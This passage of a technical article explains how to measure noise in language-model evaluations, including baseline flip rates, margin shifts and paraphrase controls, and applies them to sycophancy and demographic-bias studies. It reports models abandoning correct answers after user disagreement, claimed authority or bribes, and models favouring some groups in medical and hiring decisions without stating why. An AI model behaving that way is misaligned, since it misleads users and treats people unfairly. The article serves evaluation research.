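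When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can compare them using the difference between their scores on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the data noise cancels, but the prediction noise remains because the two models' answers are sampled independently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds across many benchmarks that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in these paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth of that from prediction noise for two versions of a model in training, tested on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

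These ratios determine how much averaging helps. With K draws per question, prediction variance falls to 1/K of its size and data variance stays the same. The table gives the standard error of the difference as a percentage of its size with one draw:

| Draws per question | Prediction error twice the data error | Prediction error six times the data error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 63% | 52% |
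| 10 | 53% | 35% |
| 36 | 47% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 45% | 16% |

On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of models with about 50% accuracy, using one draw per question, needs a difference of 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the temperature can make repeated answers more consistent without reducing the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but prediction noise dominated at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, so it could remove less of the total at the lower temperature.

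All the measurements come from tests scored for correctness, so the ratios may differ for opinions or refusals. The method still applies directly, because an evaluator can treat two versions of a prompt like two models.

### Testing whether one question has changed

Averages do not show which questions changed. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's score improves after therapy, and since 1991 they have used the Reliable Change Index to judge whether the improvement exceeds measurement error. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to single benchmark questions:

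RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S, where S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions of a model. SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the standard deviation of those shares across questions multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the test's reliability. Cacioli estimated r by splitting each question's ten draws into halves and correlating the halves. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

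Cacioli asked 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7, and compared two pairs of small models. The percentages exclude questions that were always right or always wrong in both versions:

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions analysed | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
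| Reliably worse | 28.4% | 39.0% |

So the accuracy gains of two or three points appear to be the net result of hundreds of answers changing, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Llama's accuracy fell in physics and Qwen's in law, though both models improved overall.

However, the index is too lenient for boundary items. It uses the same S for every question, 0.085 for the Llama pair, so any change of two or more answers in ten counts as reliable. A model with an unchanging 50% chance of being right would show such a change about half the time. If a new version gave the correct answer A five times instead of the seven in this section's example, the RCI would be −2.4, although the difference between 7/10 and 5/10 is not unusual by an ordinary comparison. Differences of five or more in ten are much safer to treat as real changes, since an unchanged 50–50 question produces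 them only 4% of the time.

By that standard, the Qwen result is solid. The median change among its reliably changed questions was nine answers in ten. The Llama result is less secure. Its counts also conflict, since the table's percentages imply 591 changed questions but Cacioli's effect sizes and overall rates use 426. He checked against chance by shuffling the version labels, which seems to test only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether the questions changed at all.

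Cacioli also compared the Llama results with single greedy answers. Of the 425 questions in this comparison that the index marked as changed, 179 (42%) had no greedy flip. Of the 329 greedy flips, 83 (25%) were on questions that the index marked as unchanged. Those 83 are about 5% of the unchanged questions. Cacioli mistakenly gives 25%, which is their share of the flips.

### How little a few draws establish

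If every draw gives the same answer, the observed disagreement is zero, but the true rate may not be. Suppose other answers have a combined probability of q. Then n draws all miss them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still escape notice at least 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% upper limit:

| Draws, all the same | Other answers could still have a probability of up to |
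|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A question that produced 21 identical answers could still have a minority answer that appears 13% of the time, in which case two fresh draws would disagree almost a quarter of the time. Five identical answers are compatible, or very nearly so, with a boundary item. Mixed results are just as imprecise. Seven A's in ten draws give a 95% interval of 35% to 93% for the probability of A.

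These limits apply to estimates for individual questions. With two draws on each of 200 questions, an evaluator learns almost nothing about any one question but can estimate the average disagreement with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the true figure is 20%. A few draws per question are therefore enough to set a baseline for a whole test, but not to identify the boundary items.

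### Majority voting and stable errors

"Self-consistency" has two meanings in this literature. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as a decoding method that samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common answer. When the prompt contained examples of flawed reasoning, choosing the most common of 40 sampled answers raised the accuracy of Google's LaMDA-137B from 14.9% to 23.4%. Other researchers use the term for a measure of how much repeated answers agree.

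Voting can make the answers users see more stable without changing the model's underlying answer probabilities. If the true probabilities in the example are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two single draws disagree 46% of the time. A vote over ten draws returns A about 96% of the time, so two votes disagree only about 7% of the time. If a product uses voting, its stability baseline has to come from repeated votes.

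Voting improves accuracy only when the correct answer is the most common one. If A is right, voting raises accuracy on this question from 70% to 96%, but if B is right, it lowers accuracy from 20% to about 3%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarises a study by Bahuguna in which voting made a correct answer less likely on 57% of GPQA Diamond problems for one model and 66% for another.

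The 2022 paper also found that agreement among the samples correlated with accuracy on school mathematics problems, and many later methods treat agreement as a sign of correctness. It is a real but limited sign. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all twelve correlations between agreement and correctness were positive. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than guessing (0.58 versus 0.5) on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Althoubi also cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where its agreement exceeded 0.8. Some of that agreement came from option order, since shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29.

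In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if every sample matched the wrong greedy answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy detected the inconsistent errors well, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, but scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, because answers that all match have almost no entropy.

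Reasoning seems to make errors more repeatable. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight answers to each problem. Reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, this chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were harder to spot by asking again.

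Asking a different model may reveal consistent errors better than asking the same model again. Tan and colleagues looked at questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

Answers can also vary without being wrong. McCabe and colleagues built a small set of questions with many acceptable answers, in one case 722. A model that gave a different correct answer each time it was asked such a question would have a disagreement rate of 1 and an accuracy of 100%.

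## How a missing baseline inflates a flip rate

Some evaluators count flips only among initially correct answers, as Laban and colleagues do in one of their measures. This makes sense because a model can abandon a correct answer only if it gave one. But every change they can then observe is for the worse, and some of those changes would have happened even if no user had objected.

### Why correct answers tend to get worse

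Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 40 right 60% of the time. On average, its first answers are right on the 60 stable questions and 24 of the unstable ones, so the evaluator keeps those 84. The evaluator then asks them again in fresh conversations, with no objection or other influence. The model gets the 60 stable questions right again but misses 40% of the other 24, an average of 9.6 errors and a flip rate of 11.4%.

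The model first got the 16 discarded questions wrong, but it gets 60% of them right on the second draw. These 9.6 questions offset the 9.6 that change from right to wrong, so accuracy over all 100 questions is 84% both times.

The model answered some of the 84 questions correctly by luck. Its average chance of getting them right is 88.6%, but the first score is 100% because the evaluator kept only questions the model had answered correctly. The second score falls back to 88.6%, which is an example of regression to the mean. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for medical researchers, the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up only a group chosen for its first result. Both conditions hold here, because one sampled answer per question is a noisy measurement and the evaluator retests only the questions answered correctly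 the first time.

If pᵢ is the probability of a correct answer to question i, the baseline flip rate among initially correct answers is

F₀ = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σᵢ pᵢ

This is the prediction noise from the previous section divided by the accuracy, here 0.096 / 0.84. It depends heavily on how many unstable questions the test contains:

| Unstable questions out of 100 | Right at first | Of those, wrong on the second draw | Flip rate |
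|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 2.4 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 84 | 9.6 | 11.4% |
| 80 | 68 | 19.2 | 28.2% |
| 100 | 60 | 24 | 40.0% |

Nothing influences the model in any row. The same model can therefore look more sycophantic on a harder benchmark, and a weaker model can look more sycophantic than a stronger one on the same benchmark.

Stricter screening lowers the baseline in the main example from 11.4% to 5.0% if the evaluator keeps only questions that the model got right three times in a row. But this also removes most of the unstable questions, on which an influence would be most likely to change the answer.

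The formula assumes that the second answer is an independent draw. In the same conversation, the visible first answer can make the model more likely to repeat it. Huang and Zhang found that models kept their answers to moral questions far more often than they would have with independent draws. The baseline can still be large. With the pushback deleted, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems.

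### Selected flips and overall accuracy

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives an identity that connects the flip rate among correct answers to the change in accuracy. If A is the initial accuracy, H the share of correct answers that become wrong, and R the share of wrong answers that become correct, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

In the example, this is 0.16 × 0.60 − 0.84 × 0.114, or about zero. The two rates, 0.60 and 0.114, differ so much only because many more answers start out correct than wrong.

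Zhang's own data include a similar case. When asked to revise its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 31 of its 1,220 correct answers (2.5%) and corrected 27 of its 99 wrong ones (27%). Random resampling would also produce nearly equal numbers of losses and corrections, and the model ran at a temperature of 0.6. But the experiment had no control without the request to revise, and many of the reasoning traces hit a length limit, so the cause is unclear.

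A flip rate that counts only initially correct answers can look bad even when accuracy rises. On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B changed 44 of its 230 correct answers (19%) to wrong ones but corrected 381 wrong answers, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points.

Redrawing an answer leaves accuracy unchanged because both answers come from the same distribution. (The random flips in the discussion of the FlipFlop experiment lowered accuracy because they ignored the model's own probabilities.) A fall in accuracy across all questions is therefore better evidence than a flip rate among correct answers that something shifted the model, though it doesn't show that the user's opinion caused the shift.

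Keeping only correct answers can distort other scores too. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied tests of whether a model's answer changes appropriately after someone edits its reasoning. For any outcome A and initial correctness C, they show that

average of A among correct answers − average of A among all answers = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

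The covariance is positive if the outcome is more common among correct answers and negative if it is less common. Their main test gave 1,000 arithmetic tasks to GLM-5.3, and keeping only the correctly answered ones raised the score by 7.4 points. In the example with 100 questions, selection instead lowers the share of questions on which correctness changes, from 19.2% to 11.4%, because the initially wrong answers, which it removes, are the least stable. A baseline from the full test therefore can't be subtracted from a flip rate on the selected questions.

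### What subtraction gives

A control run on the same selected questions removes the inflation, because the lucky first answers regress in both conditions.

In the first section's example, a model changed 60 of 200 answers after disagreement and 44 without it. Subtracting the control leaves 16, which is a net figure: the number of flips the disagreement caused minus the number it prevented. If the disagreement stopped the model from changing some answers, it caused more than 16 of the 60 flips.

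*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Attributing a share of cases to a cause also requires that nothing else differs systematically between the two conditions. An evaluator can meet that requirement by asking the same questions in both, but monotonicity is an assumption about the model.

The totals alone give only a range. At one extreme, the disagreement caused 16 flips and prevented none. At the other, it caused all 60 of the flips that followed it and prevented all 44 that occurred in the control. Both give a difference of 16, so the disagreement could have caused anywhere from 27% to 100% of the flips that followed it.

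Adding a challenge can prevent flips. In Tran's trivia test, a suggested wrong answer overturned 77 correct answers on its own but only 30 when a challenge came with it, so the challenge must have prevented at least 47 flips.

Tian and Pearl's lower bound holds even if monotonicity fails. If the flip rate under the influence is more than twice the baseline, more than half of the flips would not have happened without the influence. Courts have often used this threshold of two to decide whether an exposure probably caused someone's illness. In the example, the 30% flip rate is only 1.4 times the 22% baseline, so the data don't show that the disagreement caused most of the flips.

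Repeated draws on each question can narrow the range. Suppose the disagreement raises the flip probability from 10% to 50% on half of the 200 questions and lowers it from 34% to 10% on the other half. The expected totals are still 60 flips with the disagreement and 44 without it, but the disagreement causes at least 40 flips on the first half and prevents at least 24 on the second. An evaluator who picks out the questions where the rate seemed to rise needs fresh draws on them before adding up the rises, because picking them out is again selecting on noisy results.

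If outputs are exactly reproducible under greedy decoding, each question has one fixed answer in each condition. The evaluator can then list the flips that occur only with the disagreement. The list is exact for that wording and those settings, but it omits any effect on the model's less probable answers.

### Why equal pushes give unequal flip rates

A flip shows only whether an influence was strong enough to change the answer, and subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, also measured how far the influence moved the model. They tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions with two options, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They read the options' probabilities directly and averaged them over both orders of the options.

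The truth margin is the model's preference for the correct answer before any influence:

S₀ = log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

A margin of 0 is an even split. With natural logarithms, a margin of 1 gives the correct answer a probability of 73%, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. If the margin after adding a message is Sₜ, the margin shift is

ΔS = Sₜ − S₀

A negative shift favours the wrong answer. It flips the most probable answer from correct to wrong only if its size exceeds the original margin, that is, if −ΔS > S₀. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, a negative shift of size 2.7 (0.95 to 0.55) didn't flip the answer, but one of size 0.08 (0.51 to 0.49) did.

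Suppose two models each answer five questions, and a user's remark lowers every margin by 2. The first model's margins are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 5, so three of its five answers flip (60%). The second model's margins are 1.5, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so only one flips (20%). The remark moved both models equally, but the second flipped less often because it started with larger margins in favour of the true answers.

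In a second case, the average margins are equal too. One model has a margin of 3 on every question. The other has a margin of 1 on half of them and 5 on the rest. These are their flip rates:

| Push | All margins 3 | Half 1, half 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |

The second model looks more sycophantic than the first when the remark is mild, but less so when it is forceful. The flip rate depends on how many margins are smaller than the push, so it can't be determined from the average margin and the average push.

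### Separating the margin from the push

De Marez and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of message. Eight endorsed the wrong answer, and five supplied a social setting without endorsing any answer, such as a user who says they are a professor. The table shows how often the most probable answer flipped, averaged over the models and questions:

| Message added to the question | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert supports the wrong answer | 55% |
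| The user is "very sure" of it | 47% |
| A random person vouches for it | 46% |
| The user offers a bribe for it | 33% |
| The majority favours it | 21% |
| The user is "very unsure" but believes it | 17% |
| Each of the five messages that endorse no answer | Under 1% |

The study kept only questions on which the model preferred the correct answer, the same kind of selection that produced the 11.4% in the opening example. But it read the model's probabilities directly, so the selection did not depend on one random sample, and the five controls confirm that the baseline was close to zero. Instability therefore explains almost none of the flips in the upper rows.

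To compare two models, 1 and 2, on the same question and message, De Marez and colleagues split the difference between their final margins:

Sₜ(2) − Sₜ(1) = [S₀(2) − S₀(1)] + [ΔS(2) − ΔS(1)]

The first bracket is the difference in truth margin, and the second is the difference in sensitivity to the message. Suppose model 1 has a margin of 2 and a push of 3 lowers it to −1, while model 2 has a margin of 8 and a push of 5 lowers it to 3. Model 2 keeps its answer even though the message moved it further. Its final margin is 4 higher than model 1's because it started 6 higher and the message lowered it by 2 more.

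Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, has a similar effect. On the same items, it reduced the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. It raised the median truth margin by 10.75, but the median sensitivity term was −2.67, meaning the messages moved the tuned models further than the base models.

These raw numbers are hard to compare because the tuned models' margins were also 3.9 times as spread out. Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number could enlarge its margins and pushes by the same factor without flipping any greedy answers. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's values by the spread of its own margins, the tuned models' margins were still 1.10 standard deviations higher, but the difference in sensitivity was only 0.15 in their favour and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tuning therefore seems to have made the models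 more confident in the truth without making them more resistant to pressure.

Tuning made the model more robust to its most damaging message in 17 of 23 pairs of base and tuned models, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The paired comparison covers 28,704 observations but only 87 distinct questions. The 7-point average benefit holds up when the questions are resampled, but not when the model pairs are.

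Bribery is the clearest case of a large shift that barely changes the flip rate. After a bribe, the tuned models' margins were typically 7.19 higher than the base models', but their flip rate was only 0.7 points lower. The tuned models held 327 answers that the base models had flipped, and flipped 301 that the base models had held. These changes occurred among answers near the boundary and nearly cancelled out.

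Larger base models also ended with a higher margin than smaller ones in 81% of comparisons, although their flip rates did not correlate significantly with size. De Marez and colleagues conclude that the flip rate hides the benefit of size. That seems too strong, because in their comparison, going from the smallest to the largest base models rescued 716 answers and lost only 129, and this difference would show up in a flip rate.

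### Does the push need a baseline too?

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found the same threshold effect in 13 model versions from five lineages. They sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by their lead over a wrong option, then added "I think the answer is" and the wrong option's letter to the prompt. The push toward the wrong option differed between groups by a factor of two or three at most, while the lead grew several-fold, so the flip rate fell steeply as the lead increased. Models with further training flipped less often than their base versions, but the added sentence pushed them no less. Yao and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions with equal leads.

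They also included a sentence that mentions the wrong option without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B". This sentence alone had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B. Without such a control, a study could attribute to the professor's authority an effect that comes largely from mentioning the letter. The five controls De Marez and colleagues used name no answer, so merely mentioning an answer may also explain some of the flips in the upper rows of their table.

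A model can abandon an answer in conversation even if that answer had a large lead in a single prompt. When the user stated the wrong answer after the model had replied, the trained versions of OLMo-2 flipped on every question in the group with the largest leads. A conversation can change both the lead and the push toward the wrong answer, so the evaluator has to measure both in the conversation itself.

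### The same flip rate from opposite causes

An evaluator who cannot see a model's answer probabilities can use repeated sampling to detect a push that shifts them without changing the most probable answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled 20 replies per question in each condition at a temperature of 0.7.

Suppose one model is the unsteady one from the start of this section, and disagreement has no effect on it. A second model always answers all 100 questions correctly, but after disagreement it gives the correct answer only 88.6% of the time on each. Both give single-token answers, and the visible first answer has no effect. An evaluator who looks at initially correct answers would get these results:

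| Comparison | Unsteady model, no influence | Steady model, real influence |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer before and one after disagreement | 11.4% flip | 11.4% flip |
| Greedy answers before and after disagreement | 0% flip | 0% flip |
| Sampled flip rate minus the stability baseline | 0 points | 11.4 points |

The raw sampled rate overstates the influence on the first model, because instability produces all of its flips. Greedy decoding misses the influence on the second model, because the shift stays below the threshold. Only a comparison with a sampled baseline distinguishes the two models.

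## Testing whether a changed detail matters: paraphrase as the control

Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender was medically relevant. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question. Without the paraphrase result, the first figure would look like evidence of gender bias.

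The excess flip rate is 0.8 percentage points, or about seven questions. The published p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the true excess could plausibly lie anywhere between −2 and 3 points and is very unlikely to be near 14.9 points.

A 70-billion-parameter version was steadier, changing 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference is just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.038), but would not be after correcting for the four tests in this experiment. Even if the effect is real, it accounts for only about a fifth of the 7.4% flip rate.

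### Why editing one detail changes more than the detail

An evaluator can change a patient's gender by replacing "he" with "she", changing the patient's name or adding "gender: female" at the top, and each change might affect the model differently. Researchers in causal inference often assume that all versions of a treatment have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. If the assumption fails, the effect of the patient's gender depends on which words the evaluator changed.

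Yang and colleagues describe three established ways to deal with this. A researcher can define the intervention so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or work out when an average over versions is still meaningful. They use a form of the third approach and ask whether the edit changes the answers more than a harmless edit of the same size does.

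### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

How much of the text a paraphrase changes affects its usefulness as a control. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 20% would therefore understate the effect of the swap.

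To match the sizes, they count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions in the edit and divide by the length of the original text. GPT-5.2 then writes a paraphrase that should change the same share of tokens. A program measures the share actually changed and reports it back to GPT-5.2, which tries up to 50 times to get within half a percentage point of the target. If no attempt is close enough, they generally use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

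One of their texts is a 58-token message from a woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, so the paraphrase also changes one token, turning "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache".

The matching worked well for the gender edits, with 196 of 200 paraphrases within the tolerance. It worked badly for edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, with only 43 of 196 paraphrases within the tolerance and all the others changing too little. When a paraphrase changes too little, the edit is more likely to look significant, so this error can't explain a finding of no effect.

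The sneezing example also shows a weakness of the method. A "fairly intense" ache is arguably worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a model deciding whether a patient needs a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. Some flips after a paraphrase may therefore be justified, which would make the baseline too high and hide real effects of the edit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to keep its meaning.

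Their second control avoids the problem by keeping the original wording and adding a fixed sentence at the start: "A family member came with me to the appointment." This isn't perfectly neutral either, since a patient with family nearby may be safer at home. The added sentence is also the same length whichever edit is being tested, so it is a poor match for a long rewrite.

### Comparing the two kinds of change

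Each question gets both the edit and the paraphrase, so the comparison is paired. For a measure computed for every question, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the evaluator subtracts the paraphrase's value from the edit's value and tests whether the average difference is above zero. Suppose a gender swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, and the paraphrase lowers it from 0.95 to 0.92. The divergences are 0.021 and 0.003 bits, so this question contributes a difference of 0.018 bits, even though neither change flips the most probable answer.

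Each flip rate is a single number for the whole test, so Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap to compare them. From 100 questions, the program draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates both flip rates for each draw and records the difference. After 1,000 draws, the p-value is the share in which the edit's flip rate was no higher than the paraphrase's. Each draw keeps a question's two results together because a boundary item is likely to flip under both the edit and the paraphrase.

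### The MedPerturb results

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, tested whether irrelevant details affect medical advice. For one part of the study, they rewrote each of 100 patient descriptions in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain, and adding colourful language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and a group of medical students then answered three yes/no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, and needed resources such as a lab test. They concluded that gender and style influence the models more than they influence people.

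That conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the rewritten ones. Gourabathina and colleagues chose it because on some questions the models gave almost every patient the same answer. But mutual information is always low when the answers hardly vary. A model that answers "yes" for 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer scores 0.08 bits. A person who answers "yes" half the time and changes 10% of the answers scores 0.53 bits, and so looks much more stable than the model. The higher human scores may therefore be partly due to more varied answers.

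The original study also had no harmless edit for comparison. Yang and colleagues added one and repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They tested each of the 24 comparisons (four edits, three questions and two models) with five measures, using a stricter significance threshold (about 0.004) to allow for the number of tests. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, and all five came from two comparisons, both involving colourful language and the 8B model.

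The table shows the smaller model's excess flip rates on two of the questions, in percentage points:

| Edit | Manage at home, over paraphrase | Manage at home, over fixed sentence | See a doctor, over paraphrase | See a doctor, over fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gender removed | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Uncertain language | 0 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Colourful language | 17 | 26 | 6 | 9 |

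Uncertain language seems to matter when the control is one fixed sentence added to the text, but not when it is a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. In both models, the gender edits never had a significantly larger effect than either control. Faulty paraphrases are therefore less likely to have hidden a large gender effect, because the added sentence leaves the medical details unchanged.

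Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with exact repeats. They drew ten answers to each original and edited prompt at a temperature of 0.7. To estimate how much divergence chance alone would produce, they pooled the 20 answers for each patient, split them at random into two groups of ten and measured the divergence between the groups, repeating this 10,000 times. The divergence exceeded this sampling noise in 14 of the 24 comparisons, including two for the gender swap on the larger model. But 12 of the 14 were not significant when compared with the paraphrase.

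An evaluator who used only exact repeats would have reported 14 effects, including 12 that did not pass the paraphrase test. Wording may not fully explain why those 12 failed, because the two tests also use different statistics and the paraphrase test is more demanding. Yang and colleagues say they can't tell how much each difference contributed.

### Can the test detect a real effect?

A method that rarely finds an effect might be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a positive control, a case where the edit should obviously change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The flip rate was 87% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, 84 and 96 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline.

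As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. The flip rate did not rise above the baseline for either model. One of the smaller model's five measures was barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.046). So the method detects a very large effect and rarely gives a false positive, but neither control shows whether it would detect an effect of 5 points.

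With 100 patients, comparing flip rates would probably miss a gender bias that changed the advice for one patient in 20. If an edit and its paraphrase each flip about five answers, mostly for different patients, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. With the stricter threshold, the edit's flip rate would have to exceed the paraphrase's by about 8 points to count as significant.

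A simulation in the same study confirms that flip rates often miss real effects. Yang and colleagues started from the Llama models' actual scores, added random noise to represent ordinary sensitivity to wording, and then added more noise of a known size to represent the effect of the edit. With moderate effects, the Jensen-Shannon divergence detected most of them, while the flip rate and mutual information detected little more than the 5% expected from false alarms. When a model answers "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, most changes in its probabilities are too small to flip the answer.

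The gender edits also had no significant effect on the divergence, which is stronger evidence than the flip rates alone. But a non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference between the edit and a paraphrase. The more powerful measures need the probabilities of the answer tokens, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Large changes and consistent changes

Bias usually means that a detail pushes decisions in a particular direction. An edit can do this even if it changes the answers no more than a paraphrase does, and in that case a test that ignores direction will miss the bias.

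This matters for Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as granting a loan or a visa. The original study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), used 70 scenarios in which "yes" always favoured the applicant, and varied the applicant's age, race and gender. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and to disadvantage older people. Tamkin and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the scenarios in six other ways, including as a bulleted list and with typing errors. The size of the effects varied, but their direction stayed largely the same. Trying many versions in this way makes it unlikely that the result came from one peculiar wording.

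Yang and colleagues ran the scenarios on the two Llama models and compared 14 groups with a white 60-year-old man. None of the 14 comparisons was significant with paraphrase as the control, although some raw effects were large. For example, describing the applicant as Black raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

However, these tests measured the size of the changes in the answers but not their direction. Suppose that changing the applicant's race raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, whereas a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half of the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. Every change is the same size, so the test could find no difference, even though only the change of race consistently favours one group. To rule out such a bias, Yang and colleagues would have to compare the average shifts with their signs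 included. Their result does not show that the models treat the groups equally, and they point out that it doesn't contradict the original finding, which concerned a different model.

They did test direction with Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession. For each biography, they subtracted the log-odds of "professor" after the paraphrase from the log-odds after the gender swap. The coefficient they report is in effect the average of these differences, with the sign reversed when the swap made the person male, so shifts in random directions tend to cancel out.

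Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter one, far more than chance could explain. If a model had been undecided, a shift of this size would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. But most biographies were far from the decision boundary, and the larger model's excess flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points, or less than one flip in a test with 100 biographies. The MedPerturb experiment could not have found a bias of this size by counting flips.

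Comparing a changed detail directly with the paraphrase control also matters when both have significant effects. Yang and colleagues repeated Q-Pain, a 2021 study that found racial bias in whether GPT-2 Large recommended pain treatment. They found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, and in 4 of those 5, a paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts some doubt on the original interpretation, but two significant effects can still differ greatly. The researchers' directional test is more informative. Changing the patient from a white man to an Asian man lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 relative to the fixed sentence, which was significant, but by only 0.004 relative to the paraphrase.

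### Other ways to separate bias from instability

Researchers still report raw flip rates as sensitivity to a patient's identity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to 150 MedQA questions and tested six models at a temperature of 0.7. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons with the original question. The researchers did not subtract a stability baseline from this figure, although their records include ten repeated runs of each question that could have provided one.

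The added text also sometimes contradicted the question. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old white male and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. If the answer to such a prompt changed, the contradiction might be the reason. Purkayastha and colleagues reasonably call the procedure a stress test rather than a clean causal test, but the 20.3% is still hard to interpret.

Instead of measuring a separate baseline, an evaluator can use McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. Suppose a model is given 1,000 job applications in a male and a female version, and 90 decisions differ. Random flips should be equally common in both directions, so if all 90 were random, about 45 would favour the man and 45 the woman. A split of 30 to 60 would be unlikely to arise by chance, and would mean a net advantage of 3 percentage points for women.

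*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to seven models that screened job applicants. The significant effects of gender and race ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 points, and all favoured women or Black applicants. The models rarely cited gender or race as a reason in those cases.

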